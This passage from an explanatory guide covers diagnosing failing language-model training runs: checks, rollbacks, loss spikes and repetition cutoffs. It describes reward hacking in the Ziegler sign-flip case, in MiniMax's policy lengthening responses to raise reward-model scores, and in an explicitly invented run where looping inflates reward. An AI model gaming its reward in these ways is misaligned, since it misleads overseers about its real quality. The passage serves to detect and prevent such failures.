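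MiniMax responded by cutting off repetitive responses, changing how it weighted long and short responses, and tightening two limits on the updates. It reports these changes together, so their separate effects are unknown.

### The sign error in Ziegler and colleagues' run

Some failures produce normal-looking text. Ziegler and colleagues were training GPT-2 to continue passages in a chosen style, with a reward model fitted to human judgements. The policy's total reward was

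$$R=r-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $\pi$ is the policy and $\rho$ is the original model. A change to the code introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues note that this would usually produce incoherent text. Reversing the whole of $R$ gives the policy points for moving away from $\rho$, and therefore away from normal English.

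But the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. The two reversals apparently cancelled out for the penalty, leaving an objective of $-r$ minus the usual KL penalty. Training therefore favoured the text that people would rate lowest, provided it was still natural English. The labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocuous. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

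A gibberish detector would probably not have flagged the text, because it was fluent and the penalty was keeping it close to ordinary language. A chart of the reward would not have revealed the problem either, since the reversed reward would have risen. A person could have recognised the failure by reading a handful of samples.

An automatic rule might also have stopped the run. In their general method, Ziegler and colleagues had labellers compare the current policy's text with the original model's throughout training. A policy that sought the lowest ratings should have lost nearly all of these comparisons, so a rule that ended training when the policy's win rate fell well below half could have stopped the run overnight. They suggested a version of Toyota's Andon cord, which lets factory workers stop the production line. Any of the labellers, who were the people reading the output, could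 then have halted the run.

### An order of checks

The checks below are ordered roughly from least to most effort. If samples show serious harm or widespread gibberish, developers can pause the run immediately and do the remaining checks from saved files.

1. Read saved samples. These should include random responses as well as the highest-scoring ones, with their prompts and sampling settings. If 2% of responses are garbled, a reader of 50 random samples has a 64% chance of seeing at least one, and a reader of 150 has a 95% chance.
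2. Run the same weights in a second inference system, with the same prompts and temperature. If the text becomes normal, as much of DeepSeek-R1's did with another hosting company, the fault probably lies in the first system. If the training run used that system to generate its responses, however, the weights may already have learned from bad text.
3. Compare earlier checkpoints. If the text stays bad once it has gone bad, developers can test the middle checkpoint and discard half the range each time. Six tests are enough to find the first bad one among 40. They can then see which logged quantity changed first.
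4. Score the samples with an independent judge, preferably people. A second reward model built from the same base model may share the first one's errors. Developers should also run the training scorer on some garbled responses and on plain versions of them, which helps to tell over-optimisation from drift.
5. Change one training factor. Start two runs from the same sound checkpoint, one unchanged and one with a single alteration, and see whether the failure returns in only one of them.

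If several agents are training together, developers can also shuffle their messages at the fourth stage to find out whether strange wording carries information.

For the second check, comparing token probabilities is more sensitive than reading the text. MiniMax ran the same responses through its generation and training software and plotted the two sets of token probabilities against each other. The correlation was only a little above 0.9, and the reward was not growing. A layer-by-layer comparison traced most of the error to the output layer. When MiniMax computed that layer in 32-bit arithmetic, the correlation rose above 0.99 and the reward began to increase. The largest single difference is also worth recording, because a correlation summarises all tokens, and in *LongCat-Next* one badly mismatched token could be enough to cause trouble.

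The flat reward in that case looked like a local optimum, but it came from a numerical fault. An optimiser setting can have a similar effect. MiniMax used AdamW, a common algorithm that moves each weight by roughly

$$\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $m$ and $v$ are running averages of the weight's gradient and squared gradient, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Most of MiniMax's gradients were smaller than $10^{-14}$. With a steady gradient of that size and the default $\epsilon$ of $10^{-8}$, the fraction is about one in a million, so the weight barely moves. With MiniMax's choice of $10^{-15}$, the fraction is about 0.91. A developer who mistook the first case for a local optimum might train for longer or encourage exploration, and neither would address the cause.

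The fifth check fails if developers change two things at once. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) describes runs in which the training loss jumped and never recovered. The same jumps occurred with different tokenizers (the software that splits text into tokens), and the developers could not trace them to particular data. They prevented the jumps by rearranging the network's normalisation layers and lowering an AdamW setting. Because they made these changes together, the comparison does not show whether both were necessary.

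### An invented run

The figures in this example are invented. A team is training a customer-service model against a reward model, with a fixed KL penalty and a checkpoint every 100 steps.

| Step (invented log) | Reward | KL distance | Entropy | Gradient norm | Average length | Looping responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 2.1 | 6 | 0.62 | 0.4 | 310 | 0.3% |
| 800 | 2.9 | 12 | 0.55 | 0.4 | 360 | 0.4% |
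| 1,200 | 3.4 | 21 | 0.47 | 0.5 | 450 | 0.6% |
| 1,600 | 4.3 | 48 | 0.31 | 0.5 | 720 | 4% |
| 2,000 | 5.6 | 95 | 0.22 | 0.6 | 1,050 | 19% |

The reward has never fallen, and the gradient norm looks normal. But the KL distance has more than quadrupled since step 1,200, the answers are over twice as long, and nearly one in five gets stuck in a loop. This pattern fits over-optimisation or drift better than a numerical failure.

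The team reads 150 answers from step 2,000. Many start correctly and then repeat the same offer of further help twenty or thirty times. The team pauses the run because no customer would want these answers, whatever their cause.

A second inference system running the same weights produces loops in 18% of answers, and its token probabilities never differ from the first system's by more than 0.02. The generation software is therefore unlikely to be the cause. In earlier checkpoints, loops appear in 0.7% of answers at step 1,300 and 1.5% at step 1,400, so the change began at around step 1,300.

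People then compare the trained model's answers with those of the model before reinforcement learning, without knowing which is which. They prefer the trained model's 58% of the time at step 800, 64% at step 1,200, 52% at step 1,600 and 23% at step 2,000, so quality peaks long before the reward does.

The team also deletes the repeated offers from 50 of the latest answers and rescores the shortened versions with the reward model. Their average score drops from 5.6 to 3.2, so the repetition was raising the reward. This rules out harmless drift and makes a local optimum irrelevant.

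Finally, the team starts two branches from step 1,200 that differ only in their reward model. The first keeps the old reward model, and the second uses one retrained with new comparisons in which people rejected looping answers. By step 1,600, the first branch loops in 5% of its answers and wins 51% of comparisons, while the second loops in 0.5% and wins 67%. Two more pairs of branches with different random seeds give similar results. The team does not compare rewards between the branches, because scores from two reward models are not on the same scale.

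The decision is to discard everything after step 1,200 of the original run and continue the branch with the new reward model. Training longer with the old reward model would have raised scores but produced a model that served customers worse.

### Ending a run and going back

Developers first end the job so that no further updates change the weights. On large clusters this may require an explicit command, because the software restarts failed jobs automatically. They then keep the logs, including the samples, settings, random seeds, data order and code version. They also need to protect the checkpoints from around the time the problem began. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes saving a checkpoint about every 250 steps but keeping only a subset for the long term, usually one every 5,000 steps. Under a policy like that, the most useful checkpoints may be deleted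 while people are still discussing the failure.

The next steps are to return to a sound checkpoint, fix the cause and resume training. The checkpoint has to include the optimiser's running averages as well as the weights, because those averages affect the size of the next updates. If the reward model or reference model also changed during the run, the developers need the versions that match the checkpoint. Responses from the damaged policy should not go back into training.

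Resuming a run unchanged makes sense if a machine failed, but it can repeat a fault in the training. *K2-Horizon* gives an example from the pretraining of its largest model, which has 375 billion weights. Around step 199,555, the loss jumped from its usual 0.9 or so to about 18. The team went back to the checkpoint at step 199,500 and resumed ten times. Six of these attempts reached step 199,538, and five of those six spiked within the next few steps. Training finally got past this point when the team went back to step 196,000.

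More spikes followed later. Near step 200,520, the run resumed from the same checkpoint more than forty times before going back to step 200,000 solved the problem. The team deliberately set no limit on these repeats in the monitoring software, so that repeated failures would alert an engineer to a bad checkpoint.

One of the six attempts succeeded without a deeper rollback, so a single clean rerun is weak evidence that a repair worked. If each rerun had a one-in-six chance of passing without a working repair, three in a row would pass by luck only about 0.5% of the time.

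### Restarts in earlier large runs

Pretraining teams have handled loss spikes in this way for years. Pretraining maximises likelihood, so a sudden rise in loss is a warning sign, like a fall in reward in reinforcement learning. *COPUS* (2026) reports that Google's PaLM, with 540 billion weights, had roughly 20 spikes. Its developers went back to a checkpoint about 100 steps before each spike and skipped the batch of data that triggered it. Meta's team handled similar instabilities in OPT-175B by lowering the learning rate before restarting.

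Skipping the batch that triggers a loss spike may not fix the underlying problem. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) reports skipping any batch whose loss was more than 7 standard deviations from its recent level, measured over 1,000 steps, and restoring an earlier optimiser state, but the spikes came back later. The suspected cause was instability in the weights and the optimiser state.

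*Every FLOP Counts* (2025) reports that the training software for the Ling models skips the update that caused a spike, returns its data to later batches at random, and lowers the learning rate if the spike persists. Returning the data makes sense only if the batch was harmful in combination with the model's state at the time. The report attributes most spikes to such combinations, but *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) lists the cause of spikes in large runs as an open problem.

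### Stopping one response instead of the run

When only a few responses are degenerate, engineers can sometimes stop those responses instead of the whole run. During reinforcement learning, MiniMax found that complex prompts could produce very long, repetitive responses whose large gradients threatened the model's stability. It therefore ends a response once 3,000 consecutive tokens have each had a probability above 0.99. Training then continues with the other responses.

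The rule relies on repetition making further repetition more likely. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) confirms this pattern in a test with a repeated sentence, in which the probabilities of the repeated tokens rapidly approached their maximum. MiniMax's threshold is strict enough that, in practice, it catches loops in which the model is almost certain of every token. If each next token had a probability of exactly 0.99, sampling would produce 3,000 such tokens in a row only about once in 12 trillion attempts. At 0.9999, it would do so 74% of the time.

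It also saves computing time. A loop that begins at token 5,000 ends at token 8,000 instead of continuing to a limit of 40,000.

MiniMax used probabilities because string matching misses loops that vary. *Nougat* (2023) had reported the same problem in a model that converts images of academic papers into text. The model looped on 1.5% of test pages, sometimes alternating between two sentences while changing a few words. The paper's method for detecting loops also used the model's token scores, over a window of 200 tokens near the end of the text.

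The probability rule also has gaps. A single less certain word resets the count, so a loop whose wording changes every few hundred tokens can continue indefinitely. The rule could also trigger by mistake when a model is correctly copying a long file.

The rules in the table act on different things, so their thresholds are not interchangeable.

| Source | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|
| *K2-Horizon*, restart | Loss above 0.97 for 10 consecutive steps, with a peak above 1.2 | Return to the last checkpoint before the spike |
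| *K2-Horizon*, alert | A similar test over 5 steps, with thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99 | Notify the engineers |
| *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* | Batch loss more than 7 standard deviations from its recent level | Skip the batch and restore the optimiser state |
| *MiniMax-M1*, repetition | 3,000 consecutive tokens with probabilities above 0.99 | End the response |
| *MiniMax-M1*, length | Longer answers without better results | Recalibrate the reward model |
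| *LongCat-Next* | Unusually high entropy, or one token with very different probabilities in the two programs | Leave the response out of the update |

MiniMax added the length rule after other precautions had failed. It had trained the reward model on more varied data and on examples designed to expose its weaknesses, but the policy often still learned to raise its score by writing longer responses. A test before training uses text from a policy that has not yet learned to exploit the reward model, so checks during the run are also necessary.

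### False alarms

Many spikes are harmless. *BioMatrix* (2026), a report on a model trained on text and biological data, describes several that disappeared within a few steps. Its developers tested checkpoints from before and after each prominent spike on held-out data and found about the same loss. This test for lasting damage takes little compute. The *K2-V2* (2025) team also let training continue through a narrow spike, but returned to an earlier point in training after a cluster of wide ones. *Every FLOP Counts* reports that wide spikes can reduce test scores almost to the level of random guessing.

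To count spikes on a common scale, *K2-Horizon* compares the loss $y_t$ with its recent median $m_t$:

$$z_t=\frac{y_t-m_t}{1.4826\,\mathrm{MAD}_t}$$

$\mathrm{MAD}_t$ is the median distance from the recent median, so one extreme value hardly affects it. A spike begins when $z_t$ exceeds 5. One spike lasted a single step and reached a $z_t$ of about 15, but the loss was only 1.07, against a usual 0.89. It would not have met the restart rule, and training continued unaffected. In another spike, the loss rose to 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps. When training resumed from an earlier checkpoint, the loss stayed normal over the same steps.

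Requiring several bad readings in a row prevents many false alarms. Suppose 0.5% of healthy responses loop, each batch has 512 responses, and six or more loops in a batch trigger an alarm. About 4.6% of healthy batches will then trigger a false alarm. If the batches are independent, the chance that three consecutive healthy batches all reach the threshold should be only about 1 in 10,000. Waiting for three such batches delays the alarm by two batches.

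Fixed thresholds can also become outdated. When the K2-Horizon team changed the mixture of training data, the average loss rose from 0.88 to 1.10. A threshold of 0.97 would then have caught ordinary steps as well as spikes. In reinforcement learning, harder prompts can lower the reward even though the policy has not become worse. Testing the policy on a fixed set of prompts helps to tell whether the prompts have become harder or the policy has become worse.

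The gradient norm gives little early warning. In the K2-Horizon data, it predicted a spike only in the last ten steps before it, when the gradient norm may already have been part of the spike. It is mostly useful afterwards, as a clue to the cause.

An unnecessary rollback discards useful training. The deepest rollback for the largest K2-Horizon model went back 4,217 steps, which means repeating about 141 billion tokens of training. But missing a real failure can ruin the rest of the run. In the chemistry models, training continued after an undetected jump but failed to converge. An alert that prompts a person to check the run can therefore be sensitive, while a rule that discards work automatically should require stronger evidence.

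### Why a rising reward is no reason to continue

Reward should rise in a healthy run, but it also rises with over-optimisation and often with drift. Suppose it rises in 95% of healthy runs and 90% of runs with a flawed scorer. Seeing it rise then multiplies the odds that a run is healthy rather than flawed by only about 1.06. Ziegler and colleagues found that letting the policy move further from the original model earned more reward but made the text less natural.

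Waiting to stop a failing run can make recovery harder, because further updates make high-scoring gibberish more common and leave fewer good responses for training to reinforce. A higher score would not have made Facebook's garbled 2017 runs useful, because the bots still could not have talked to people.

Independent measurements can justify continuing a run despite worrying signs in its log. MiniMax's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 68% to 80% during training, while its responses grew to an average of more than 20,000 tokens. The growth in length alone might suggest padding, but it accompanied a real improvement.

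An RLVR run that produces correct answers with unreadable reasoning is harder to judge, because scores on independent tests of the answers will also keep improving. If people need to read the reasoning, for example to check how the model reached a decision, the developers should stop the run and make the reasoning readable again, even if accuracy drops somewhat. If people need only the answers, the developers could let the run continue while watching for the rise in entropy or mismatch that preceded collapse in other runs.
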